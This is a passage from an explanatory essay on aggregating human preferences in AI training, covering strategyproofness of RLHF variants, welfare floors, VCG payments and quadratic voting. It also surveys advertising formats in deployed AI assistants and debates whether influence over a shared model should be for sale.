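The loss grows as the votes become more even. Wojtowicz and colleagues say the losses are moderate because people in the kidney and food data mostly agree on which features are good and disagree on how much they matter. That can't be the whole explanation, because the loss is larger in the food data than in Community Alignment, where people also disagree on which features are good. People who agree that poverty and distance both matter can still vote differently when the poorer recipient is further away.

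The percentages also depend on how the researchers measured intensity. They fitted each person's weights with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives larger weights to people who choose more consistently. A careful annotator with mild opinions could therefore count as having strong ones.

The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. In a check on 200 participants, the fitted weights predicted 60% of held-out choices, but their probabilities scored worse than a constant guess of 50%. Some of the apparent disagreement in that dataset may be estimation error.

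### Harm floors

A provider may care less about strategyproofness than about protecting individuals. Under the rule with the highest total welfare, person 3 has a welfare of −0.50, so she would be better off with a coin toss. Because welfare is linear in the impact, the provider can require a minimum welfare for each person and still solve the problem with linear programming.

Suppose nobody may fall below a floor of −0.25. The best model then always gives the warm reply but gives the detailed one only half the time. This puts person 3 exactly at the floor and lowers the total from 0.75 to 0.50. The provider would get the same result by counting person 3 twice, because the summed weights would then be (0, 1) and the group would be indifferent between detailed and brief replies. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, a floor works like extra weight given only to the people who would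 otherwise fall below it.

A strict floor on welfare can rule out any improvement. In the example, if nobody may do worse than under the coin toss, the coin toss is the only feasible choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest other floors, which either let each person lose at most a fixed fraction of her best possible welfare or guarantee her at least what she would get from a random dictatorship.

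On Community Alignment, some annotators did worse than a coin toss under the welfare-maximising rule, under ordinary RLHF and under random dictatorship. Welfare floors for individual annotators removed the largest losses but lowered average welfare, more so as the floors became stricter. A small number of annotators accounted for most of this reduction. If one of them left, her floor would no longer apply and everyone else would gain.

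Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that floors are strategyproof, and a person can easily exploit them. If person 3 doubles her reported weights to (−2, −2), the provider believes she loses twice as much as she does. To keep her reported welfare at or above −0.25, it has to cut her true loss to 0.125 or less.

### Is ordinary RLHF strategyproof?

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof, while Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that existing RLHF methods are not. The two results are consistent because they concern different methods.

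Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels. If the training queries have the same mix as deployment queries, the model has the same effect as a lottery in which the provider draws a random rater for each query and gives the reply that rater would pick. If raters always pick the reply they prefer, the lottery is a vote on each query, and raters do best by labelling honestly. If every rater also labels the same share of each query, the lottery is a random dictatorship.

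In Kleine Buening and colleagues' first example, rater 1 prefers reply b and rater 2 prefers reply a. With noise-free labels, each rater votes for their preferred reply, and the pooled model gives each reply half the time. Rater 1 would like the model to give b more often, but she has already voted for b and can't exaggerate her preference any further.

A rater can exaggerate if her honest labels follow the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. An honest rater 1 then picks reply b 56% of the time and rater 2 picks it 38% of the time, so the model gives b 47% of the time. If rater 1 always picks b, the model gives it 69% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under noisy labelling this kind of exaggeration always benefits the rater, and that exaggerating more always benefits her more. At its most extreme, it means always picking the reply she prefers, which many people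 would call honest. Once everyone does this, the labels are noise-free, so in the strategyproof case everyone is already exaggerating as much as possible.

Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the difference between the two papers to this noise, but it explains only part of the difference. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues examine, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, also use the reports differently. They estimate raters' weights and then always give the reply with the highest reported total or the highest reported minimum. Under these methods, when rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth, the probability of b jumps from 0 to 100%. The same pretence changes nothing in the noise-free pooled model, because she votes for b either way.

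An older method shows that removing information about intensity is not enough. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) estimated a list of weights for each of 1.3 million Moral Machine participants and averaged the lists. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse this averaging in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* They treat each list as a vector and scale it to length 1, so nobody can gain influence by reporting larger numbers.

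Suppose two thirds of people care only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and one third only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). If everyone reports honestly, the average points much closer to detail, and the minority gets its way in about 30% of disputed cases, slightly less than its share of the population. If the majority instead reports (0.87, −0.5), its pretended dislike of warmth cancels the minority's weight, so the average points straight at detail and the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the game has a stable outcome in which neither group randomises its report. A random dictatorship would give the minority a third of the disputed cases.

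| Method | What a report can express | What the deployed model does | Can a lie pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF, noise-free labels | Which reply is better | Matches the average effect of the votes | No |
| Pooled RLHF, noisy labels | Also how much better, through how often the rater picks it | Matches the average effect of the labels | Yes, by exaggerating |
| Pessimistic Social Welfare, MaxMin-RLHF | Any weights | Gives the reply with the best reported total or minimum | Yes |
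| Averaged weights of length 1 | The relative size of the weights | Gives the reply that the average favours | Yes |

The deployed model also explains why Siththaranjan and colleagues' result on the Borda count does not contradict the first row. In the earlier example with four replies, the rater gained by pretending to like A least because the lie changed which reply ranked first. Under the lottery over raters, he would have lost his votes on the pairs A–C and A–D by telling the same lie, and gained nothing on any other pair.

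The strategyproofness result covers only a model that reproduces the raters' choices on average. Developers usually optimise the language model further against the reward model, so that it gives high-scoring replies more often than raters picked them, and the result doesn't cover such a model.

Noise-free labels are also unrealistic. In the kidney data, people who saw the same question again gave a different answer 6.9% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the gap between honest noisy RLHF and a random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as people become more decisive, but their bound on the gap is loose if anyone is nearly indifferent on even one query.

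### Two replies, fixed features and known queries

The theory covers only two possible replies per query. With three or more replies and unrestricted preferences, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, so a majority vote would no longer be strategyproof. A random dictatorship would still be strategyproof, but it would never select a shared second choice, as in the proof of the $1/k$ bound.

The guarantees also need fixed features that capture what people care about. They hold exactly if developers freeze the model's internal representation and train only a linear layer on top of it. To test the assumption that preferences are linear, Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared terms, which improved both measures of prediction only for kidney allocation. Wrongly assuming linear preferences would have reduced total welfare by about 1% in that dataset and by at most 4% in the others.

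Turning a lottery into one model requires knowing which queries will arrive. In the warmth example, the single model matches the lottery only if both queries are equally common. If users send only the query with the smaller difference, they get the warmer reply 60% of the time instead of 67%. A provider that runs the lottery directly avoids this problem because it decides each query as it arrives.

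Nobody in the four datasets had a reason to misreport, so the experiments measure what is lost by using strategyproof rules, but not how much misreporting those rules prevent. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that misreporting isn't a major problem for today's chatbots, but expect it to matter more as AI systems make higher-stakes decisions.

Finally, someone has to set each stakeholder's chance of being picked in the lottery. In ordinary RLHF, the choice of raters does this implicitly, since a firm that supplies 30% of the labels on every query in effect has a 30% chance of being picked. With noise-free labels, that firm can't gain by changing its answers, but it can gain by supplying more of them.

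## Advertising in deployed AI assistants, 2025 to 2026

In most of the auctions that researchers have proposed since 2023, an advertiser pays to change the wording of a reply. Companies that run AI assistants have since begun to sell advertising, but none of the products described below is sold as a way to change the wording of an answer outside a labelled ad. OpenAI sells space below ChatGPT's answers and promises that advertisers cannot affect the answers. Google is testing sponsored entries inside lists that its AI writes, as well as ads whose text its model composes for each search.

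### Ads below ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January shortly before ChatGPT began showing ads, lists five principles for them. Under one of these, "answer independence", ads do not influence answers and are always separate and labelled.

ChatGPT's first ads ran in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), each ad is labeled "sponsored" and visibly separate from the answer. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18, and it keeps ads away from conversations about health or politics.

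According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and by default the model has no access to which ad a user was shown. The ads system does use the conversation to choose a relevant ad. Advertisers never see the conversation and receive only totals, such as views and clicks.

That last rule would make it hard to run an auction like MOSAIC, in which every advertiser values several candidate replies to a user's question, because advertisers can't do this without seeing the conversation. OpenAI could hold a copy of each advertiser's reward model and score the replies itself, but the advertiser would then have to trust OpenAI to apply the model correctly. In the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, Asad Awan, the company's head of monetisation, says that advertisers bring the budgets and OpenAI makes the decisions. He gives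 the privacy of conversations as a reason why OpenAI has to do the matching.

ChatGPT's advertising programme grew quickly, reaching an annualised revenue of $1 billion by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*.

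Since then, ads have also appeared while ChatGPT generates an image, and they disappear when the image is ready. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) quotes a user who saw one on 10 November and said his conversation had nothing to do with dogs or pet food. One complaint is little evidence of how well ads are matched to conversations, but an ad shown during a wait doesn't need to fit the conversation as closely as one that follows an answer.

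### From paying for views to bidding for clicks

At first, advertisers paid for every thousand times ChatGPT displayed their ad, whether or not anyone clicked. In May 2026, OpenAI added per-click bidding and a website where businesses can buy ads directly (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By the end of August, most campaigns used either per-click bidding or bidding aimed at a result such as a sale.

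OpenAI has also changed how it describes ad ranking. In February, it said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. By October, its help page listed both relevance and advertisers' bids among the ranking factors.

OpenAI doesn't give a formula there, but a common way to combine the two is to multiply the bid by the chance of a click. Suppose someone asks for an enchilada recipe. A cookware shop bids $2 per click and 1% of users would click on its ad, while a grocery service bids $1 and 3% would click. Over 1,000 displays, the shop's bid is worth $20 to the platform and the grocery service's is worth $30, so the grocery service wins.

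As in Vickrey's auction, the grocery service can safely bid what a click is worth to it if the platform charges only the lowest bid that would still have won, which is $0.67 here. On its pages about ranking and click bids, OpenAI doesn't say whether it charges that amount or the full $1.

Either way, this is much easier than pricing influence over text, because each advertiser reports a single number, the platform compares a few finished ads, and the assistant's answer above the ads is the same whichever ad wins. Bidding for sales is a little harder because OpenAI learns about purchases through a tracking pixel and a data connection that advertisers install, so its system depends partly on records that an advertiser could distort.

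### Sponsored entries and sponsored text at Google

Google started earlier, in October 2024, when it began testing ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of some search results, according to PPC Land. It began testing ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, in the United States in May 2025. In late October 2026, Google announced that it would bring these ads to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada. Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that American users will also see sponsored results when they ask follow-up questions.

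Many of these ads are ordinary listings next to an AI-written answer. In May 2026, Google began testing two formats that are closer to the answer, both described in its *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). The first, Highlighted Answers, puts an ad into a list of recommendations. If a user asks for the best language apps for a trip, an advertiser's app can appear on the list with the label "Sponsored".

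How much this harms the user depends on whether the sponsored app is added to the list or replaces another one, which Google does not specify. Adding a sixth app to a list of five does little harm. If the ad replaces the fifth-best app, payment has changed the advice, even though the label is accurate. Google says only that such ads must be highly relevant and of high quality. In Han and Dai's auction, by contrast, an advertiser must bid more when the unpaid content is better, so the threshold for showing an ad is explicit.

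In the second format, Conversational Discovery ads, Google's model Gemini writes the ad. In Google's example, a user asks for low-maintenance ways to make their home smell like a spa or a rainy forest, and Gemini picks out the features of the advertised product that fit the request. Duetting and colleagues designed the token auction for a similar setting, a marked commercial space containing generated text. Here, however, one advertiser gets the whole space, so Gemini doesn't need to combine several parties' preferences word by word.

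Both formats also include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", a passage in which Gemini summarizes information about the product. It is independent in the sense that the advertiser doesn't write it, but it appears because someone paid for the ad. For a related format in ordinary search, Google tells advertisers that Gemini will write an explainer "highlighting why your product may be the right choice for them", which is a sales pitch even though Gemini writes it.

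Advertisers reach the new formats through Google's existing automated campaigns, such as Performance Max, and don't bid on wording. Another programme, Direct Offers, has run as a pilot since January 2026. Retailers upload discounts and other promotions, and Gemini is meant to combine them into a deal that suits the search. Google says these offers will now appear in the AI Mode response itself.

### Agents that speak for a brand

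OpenAI is also experimenting with generated advertising, but outside ChatGPT's answers. In September 2026 it announced a test of Sponsored Agents (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). Clicking on one of these ads opens a separate chat within ChatGPT with an agent that represents the business. The furniture retailer Wayfair confirmed to Digiday that it is taking part on a limited scale, with safeguards including some for product accuracy (*OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format*).

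An agent speaking for a real shop could invent offers, so accuracy is a reasonable concern. In the token auction's demonstration, the model made up a free fourth night at a resort.

Inside such a chat, the business can influence every sentence, and no other party competes for that influence. The user has at least chosen to enter it, unlike someone who asks an assistant for neutral advice and gets a reply that bids have changed.

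### Perplexity and Anthropic

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, tried letting advertisers sponsor the follow-up questions that it suggests after an answer. According to The Keyword, these questions carried an ad label, and Perplexity's AI wrote them instead of the brand. An anonymous website, *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*, reports that Perplexity gave up advertising in February 2026 and cited trust as the reason.

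Anthropic has decided against ads in conversations with its assistant, Claude, and advertised that decision during the Super Bowl, according to AI News.

| Form of influence | Example | Who writes the paid text | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad beside the answer | ChatGPT ads | The advertiser | On sale in 89 countries |
| Sponsored entry inside the answer | Google's Highlighted Answers | The advertiser and Gemini | In testing |
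| Generated text within a labelled ad | Google's Conversational Discovery ads | Gemini | In testing |
| Separate sponsored chat | OpenAI's Sponsored Agents | The brand's agent | In testing |
| Answer whose wording depends on bids | MOSAIC, LLM-Auction | The assistant | Research papers |

### Promises under commercial pressure

These policies can change quickly. In March 2026, Google said that people who connected apps such as Gmail to AI Mode saw no ads there. By October it was testing ads for these users, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. Google had warned in March that ads would probably come, so it didn't break a promise, but the ad-free version lasted only about seven months.

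OpenAI's promise is firmer, because OpenAI says its answers will always be independent of ads. It also has ambitious goals for ad revenue, which Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) lists as $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Even if ads had earned at the August rate since January, OpenAI would have taken in less than $0.7 billion by the end of August. To reach its 2026 goal, it would then have to earn more than five times the August rate for the rest of the year.

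Google has a similar problem. Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%* reports that Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors that AI Mode had been earning less from ads. Both companies therefore have a reason to look for ad formats that people notice and click on more, and putting ads inside the answer is an obvious option. The main deterrent is the risk of losing users' trust. Dan Taylor, a Google vice-president for ads, has said that an ad shown too early in a conversation feels intrusive and creates "a trust problem".

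### How an outsider could check

A user can see whether an ad has a label but can't tell whether advertising influenced the unlabelled text above it. Suppose an assistant names a hotel chain in 20% of its replies about a city, and this rises to 23% after the chain starts to advertise. In the closed form for fine-tuning, with λ = 1, a reward of 0.18 for naming the chain would produce that change. An auditor would need about 2,900 replies from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% would take about 80 of each.

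Even a clear rise wouldn't prove that money caused it. The company may have updated its model in the meantime, or the chain may have launched a wider campaign that put more about it on the web.

Free ChatGPT users can turn off ads in return for lower usage limits, and OpenAI says that doing so doesn't change the answers. An auditor could test this by asking the same questions from free accounts with and without ads and counting how often the answers name each advertiser. If the ads system were influencing the answers, the counts would probably differ.

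If a company trained its model to favour advertisers, this test would miss it, because users with and without ads would get the same slanted answers. An auditor would then need access to the training data and reward models, or an older version of the model to compare with.

### What the companies' own figures are worth

OpenAI reported in March, without publishing numbers, that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. The programme was then less than two months old and placed ads below the answer, so these results don't show how people would react to sponsored text inside a reply.

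According to Business Today, Google says that sponsored product listings in AI Mode get more clicks than unpaid ones. This may be because the ads are useful, because they have better positions or pictures, or because users miss the label. Google also cites a survey of 13,189 online shoppers who already used its AI search features for shopping. In that survey, 75% said that AI Mode helps them decide faster and with more confidence, but the question wasn't about ads.

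To measure the effect of embedded ads, a company would have to randomly assign users to see the same answer with or without a sponsored entry, then ask what they noticed and record what they chose. Clicks alone can't distinguish a helpful suggestion from one that users mistook for neutral advice.

The evidence from advertisers is mixed too. OpenAI cites one online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, but OpenAI chose that example itself. An executive at the agency Zeno Group told Digiday that for the most part the return on investment "just hasn't been there".

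### Selling a place is unlike selling a share of training

The sales figures show that many firms will pay to appear next to an AI-written answer, but not what they would pay to change the answer, because OpenAI doesn't sell such changes and Google sells only labelled entries.

Ads in deployed assistants provide little evidence about how to price influence over training. An ad in ChatGPT has one buyer and a label, the platform can charge for a click, and the ad disappears when the campaign ends. A group that pays to shape a fine-tuned model changes unlabelled replies for everyone who uses it, and there may be no click to show which reply the payment affected. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, the group's payment would depend on how much worse off the other groups are with the resulting model, which an advertiser's bid for a click does not measure.

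## Whether influence over a shared model should be for sale

The payments Sun and colleagues propose can keep groups honest when they buy influence over a shared model, but whether such influence should be for sale is a separate question. The philosopher Michael Sandel (2013) argues that economics is a poor guide to what should be for sale, because economists treat their subject as a value-neutral science of behaviour. Most of the relevant arguments come from an older dispute about selling votes.

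### What a price does that a vote cannot

Christopher Freiman argues in *Vote Markets* (2014) that the law should let people sell their votes. In one of his examples, 50.01% of voters barely prefer candidate A, while the other 49.99% want candidate B so badly that they will emigrate if A wins. A would win an ordinary election. If votes were for sale, B's supporters could buy enough to win from voters who would rather have the money. He adds that legislators already trade votes on one bill for votes on another and that prosecutors rarely object.

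A vote on a model's behaviour likewise doesn't show how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. In an earlier example, one person would gain 10 from the first of two replies, and two people would each gain 1 from the second. The majority picks the second reply. Under a VCG rule, the first person gets her reply, pays the 2 that the others lose in total, and still gains 8.

A VCG charge also avoids a problem with ordinary vote buying, which Freiman illustrates with an example from the economist Greg Mankiw. Andy, Ben and Carl vote on a $9 project that would cost each of them $3 in tax. It is worth $8 to Andy and nothing to the others, so they vote it down. If Andy buys Ben's vote for $4, the project passes. Andy and Ben each gain $1, but Carl loses $3. Freiman agrees with Sandel's reply that Carl would also be worse off if Andy had persuaded Ben, which is legal. He adds that even a vote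 cast without any deal can leave other people worse off.

A VCG mechanism doesn't need this defence, because Andy would have to pay $6, the combined losses of Ben and Carl, for a project worth $5 to him after tax. He would drop the project, which is the efficient outcome.

### Willingness to pay depends on wealth

However, the charge measures harm in money, and money means less to people who have more of it. Suppose the two groups in the running example care equally about their favourite answers, but group 1 is richer and would pay twice as much for the same benefit. Even if both groups report honestly, group 1's report is then twice as large as group 2's, and the probability of A rises from 50% to 73%.

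| | Group 1 (richer) | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Payment in money | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| What the payment costs the group, in units of reward | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| What the group keeps, in units of reward | 0.50 | 0.19 |

If both groups had the same means, each would keep 0.38. The mechanism worked as designed, since the outcome maximises the sum of the groups' values in money, minus the KL penalty. But that sum is hard to defend as a measure of welfare. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people who want AI systems to follow aggregated preferences often appeal to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. The theorem supports adding up people's utilities, which is different from adding up what they would pay. The paper also argues that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's ideal may often do better in practice with a rule that doesn't maximise a sum.

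Freiman replies to the wealth objection that rich people already have more political power in democracies that ban vote sales, and that the usual remedies, redistribution and spending limits, would work for vote purchases too. He also doubts that anyone would offer the poor irresistible sums. When two candidates bought votes in a county election in Georgia, they paid only $20 to $40 per vote, although the margin was 31 votes out of about 11,000.

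Those prices can also support the opposite conclusion. Switching 16 votes would have reversed the result and cost at most $640 at the going rate. Rich people can easily afford influence at that price, and poor people who sell theirs get little for it.

A spending limit is also a crude remedy for a shared model. If the provider limited each group's report to 1.5 times the standard value per member, A's probability would fall from 73% to 62%. But the limit would also stop a poor group that cared twice as much from reporting its true value.

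A better remedy is to give group 1's money a weight of one half, using the weighted version of VCG that Nath and Sandholm describe. The model then returns to 50/50. Group 1 pays 0.24, which hurts its members as much as a payment of 0.12 hurts group 2's, and both groups still do best by reporting honestly. The provider has to set the weight in advance, so it needs to know how much money is worth to each group. A hospital's published accounts offer a rough guide, but most groups publish nothing comparable and would have a reason to look poor.

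### People who never submit a bid

A VCG payment covers only the harm to parties that take part. Suppose the two groups are hospitals, and their patients, a third group of the same size, want B but have no say. Group 1's participation lowers the share of B answers from 73% to 50%, so the patients lose 0.23. Group 1's payment of 0.12 includes none of this loss.

In *Noxious Markets*, the philosopher Debra Satz lists four features that can make a market objectionable: it does extreme harm, it undermines people's standing as equals, some of the people it affects lack information or have no part in the deal, or one side is so vulnerable that it would accept almost any terms. Her example of a market that affects people with no part in the deal is the trade in "blood diamonds", which funds civil wars. The patients also have no part in the deal, though their case is much milder.

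One technical solution is for the provider to add an estimate of the patients' rewards to its objective as a fixed term, as it does with the KL penalty. A's probability then falls to 27%, and group 1 pays 0.08 for its smaller influence. The hospitals still do best by reporting honestly, because their reports don't affect the estimate.

That leaves the question of who should represent the patients. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone an AI system will affect. If a developer can't ask them all, it could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. It could also let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust, who may delegate it again. Small children and animals might need their own dedicated representatives.

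Current practice is much less careful. Conitzer and colleagues point out that developers have often recruited raters through labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population, so their welfare guarantee doesn't cover an affected group that has no raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats who gets included as part of the alignment problem, which it describes as finding fair principles for incorporating the different values people hold.

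### Equal standing

Weights and proxies are meant to make the market work better, but some critics think that certain things should not be sold at all, even in a perfect market. Satz (2023), in *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*, imagines a sale of votes in which everyone is fully informed and has equal market power, and both buyer and seller gain. She still objects, because the sale distorts the norm of one person, one vote, and because voters don't fully own their votes as individuals.

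In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1990), Anderson asked how to tell which goods belong on the market. A Pomona College class handout, *Anderson's criticism of markets*, summarises an answer. Market goods are those that people properly enjoy exclusively and for their own reasons, and a dissatisfied customer leaves ("exit") instead of arguing for a change ("voice"). Public roads, parks and schools are political goods, which citizens share and should govern by voice.

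Satz and Sandel disagree about what is wrong with selling such things. Sandel argues that a market can corrupt a good by encouraging people to value it in the wrong way. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, Satz replies that this gives little guidance about where markets belong, and that people's objections to markets are usually about inequality. She points to a chain of kidney transplants that linked 60 people, in which patients' relatives and friends bartered organs on their behalf and nobody could buy one. People respond very differently to such chains than to kidney markets, although people exchange kidneys in both. Sandel answers in Boston Review's *Keeping Markets in Their Place* that people also disagree about what fairness means. He thinks we can't judge whether people should be able to pay to skip a queue without asking what the queue is for.

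Anderson's distinction between exit and voice seems the most useful one for shared models. A hospital that dislikes a jointly owned note-writing model can leave and buy another. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. But they also mention a US federal government that wants a single system for all its citizens. Someone who asks that system about her benefits can't switch to another government's model. If a company had paid to shape the answer, she would also lack an equal voice.

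Freiman replies to Satz and Sandel that their principle would forbid too much. If the law could require votes to serve the common good, it could also make it a crime for a farmer to vote for his own subsidy. This is a serious objection to a legal ban, but a provider that decides not to sell influence doesn't prosecute anyone and only needs a good reason to choose another rule. Freiman also says that his argument doesn't settle whether anyone should set up a vote market in practice.

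### Wages and charges

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical. Computing exact VCG payments for fine-tuning takes an extra training run for every group, and someone has to collect the money. Five hospitals with a contract could manage this, but a developer would have to bill thousands of raters who expected to be paid for their work.

A wage pays raters for their time and doesn't depend on what they think of the replies, but a charge for influence does. If a developer deducted Park and colleagues' charges from wages, raters could earn different amounts for the same work. For example, suppose two raters give the first of two answers a probability of 0.2 and a third gives it 0.6. If the developer pools these probabilities by the geometric mean, the third rater's charge is 0.07 and the others' are 0.02 each.

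This difference in pay makes honesty the best choice, because the third rater's report moves the pooled opinion furthest from what the others want. But the developer may have hired her because she belongs to a minority, and it would then pay her less for saying what that minority thinks. Flat wages avoid this problem, but they give raters no financial reason to be honest.

### Sharing costs by agreement

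Charges are easiest to defend inside a group that has agreed to them. For example, most of the objections are weaker when several hospitals have similar budgets, are free to leave, and share a model that only formats their internal notes, which affects few outsiders. Before they know which disputes will arise, the hospitals can agree on the payment rule and on what happens to the surplus, although no rule can return all of it to them without weakening the incentives.

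The hospitals' agreement to charge one another covers only the hospitals. If the model starts to advise patients, the hospitals also have to consider the patients' interests, and the agreement doesn't settle how much those interests should count.

### Credits that are not money

A provider can keep wealth from affecting influence by giving every party the same number of credits, which can be spent only on influence. However, VCG payments don't work when charged in these credits. They require quasi-linear utility, under which a party loses something it values whenever it pays, and credits with no other use are worthless once the decision is over.

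Suppose each group in the running example has a budget of 1 credit. If group 1 claims triple its size, the charge is 0.83 and A's probability is 88%. With real money, the group would be left with a value of only 0.05 after the charge. With credits, it gives up nothing of value, so it keeps the full 0.88. Group 2 has the same reason to lie, and when both do, the model ends up at 50/50 even if one group cares much more than the other.

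Credits work better if they have to last for many decisions, because a group that spends them now has less influence later. But the value of a saved credit depends on which disputes come up later and how many credits the other groups have left, and it falls to zero at the last decision, so VCG's guarantee doesn't directly apply to credits. The artificial credits that Burke proposed for sellers in recommender systems have the same weakness.

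### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets parties spread their influence over several issues. Casting $v$ votes on an issue costs $v^2$ credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) writes the number of votes for an issue as

$$\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of credits that person $i$ spends on it.

The price rises with each vote so that people reveal how much they care. At a flat price, someone who thinks one vote is worth buying would buy as many as she can. Under the quadratic rule, she stops when the next vote is no longer worth its price, so someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), Lalley and Weyl proved that only quadratic pricing leads to efficient decisions whatever values people hold, if each voter treats the effect of an extra vote as fixed.

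*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) lists three ways to hand out the credits. Everyone can get the same number, shareholders can get them in proportion to their shares, or people can buy them. If credits cost money, the richer group 1 buys twice as many votes as group 2, and the wealth objection applies again.

Suppose three hospitals each have a budget of 100 credits and must decide how long the model's notes should be and whether it should give more drug warnings. Hospitals 1 and 2 divide their votes in proportion to how much they care about each issue, while hospital 3 cares only about warnings.

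| Hospital | Votes on note length | Votes on warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 for long notes | 6 for more |
| 2 | 6 for short notes | 8 for more |
| 3 | None | 10 for fewer |
| Result | Long notes win by 2 | More warnings win by 4 |

If hospital 2 can guess how the others will vote, it can win on both issues. It casts only 5 votes for more warnings, which is still enough to win, and spends its other 75 credits on 8.66 votes for short notes. So quadratic voting with a fixed budget isn't strategyproof.

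The budget also partly hides how strongly each hospital feels, which the votes were meant to reveal. Hospital 3 spends all its credits on warnings, whether it considers the warnings a matter of life and death or a minor annoyance, because it can't use the credits for anything else. Its ballot shows that it cares more about warnings than about note length, but not whether it cares more about warnings than hospital 1 does.

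*Toward Web 4.0* reports two more weaknesses of quadratic voting. When voters share a goal but some know more than others about which proposal is better, the rising price of each extra vote can lead the better-informed to abstain, and a flat price can then work better. The system is also vulnerable to fake accounts. A hospital that spends 100 credits under one name gets 10 votes, but it gets 20 if it splits the credits equally among four names.

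### Who sets the weights

If every party gets equal credits, someone has to decide who counts as one party. A hospital chain with three sites that gets three budgets has three times as much to spend as an independent hospital. Other rules that don't use money require similar choices. Someone has to set the odds in a random dictatorship, choose the raters whose median is used, or set the minimum welfare each person is guaranteed.

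These decisions can matter as much as wealth. In the running example, if the provider gives group 1 a weight of 2 and charges nothing, the model also moves from 50% to 73%, and group 2 loses as much reward as it did when group 1 was rich.

Unequal weights aren't always unfair. Democratic votes are usually required to be anonymous, meaning that swapping two people's ballots must not change the result, and this rules out weighted votes. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a developer might have good reasons to depart from this requirement, because some raters have more experience than others, and some influence one another, so their answers aren't fully independent. They leave open whether democratic norms should apply to AI in the same way as to elections.

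A ban on payments doesn't stop firms from buying influence, because they can still pay for more labels. A provider that wants to prevent this has to limit how much each firm's labels count, which again means setting weights. It could publish those weights, with its reasons, before it collects any reports. The parties could then object to a weight before it affects the model, and the provider couldn't adjust the weights afterwards to get the result it wanted.
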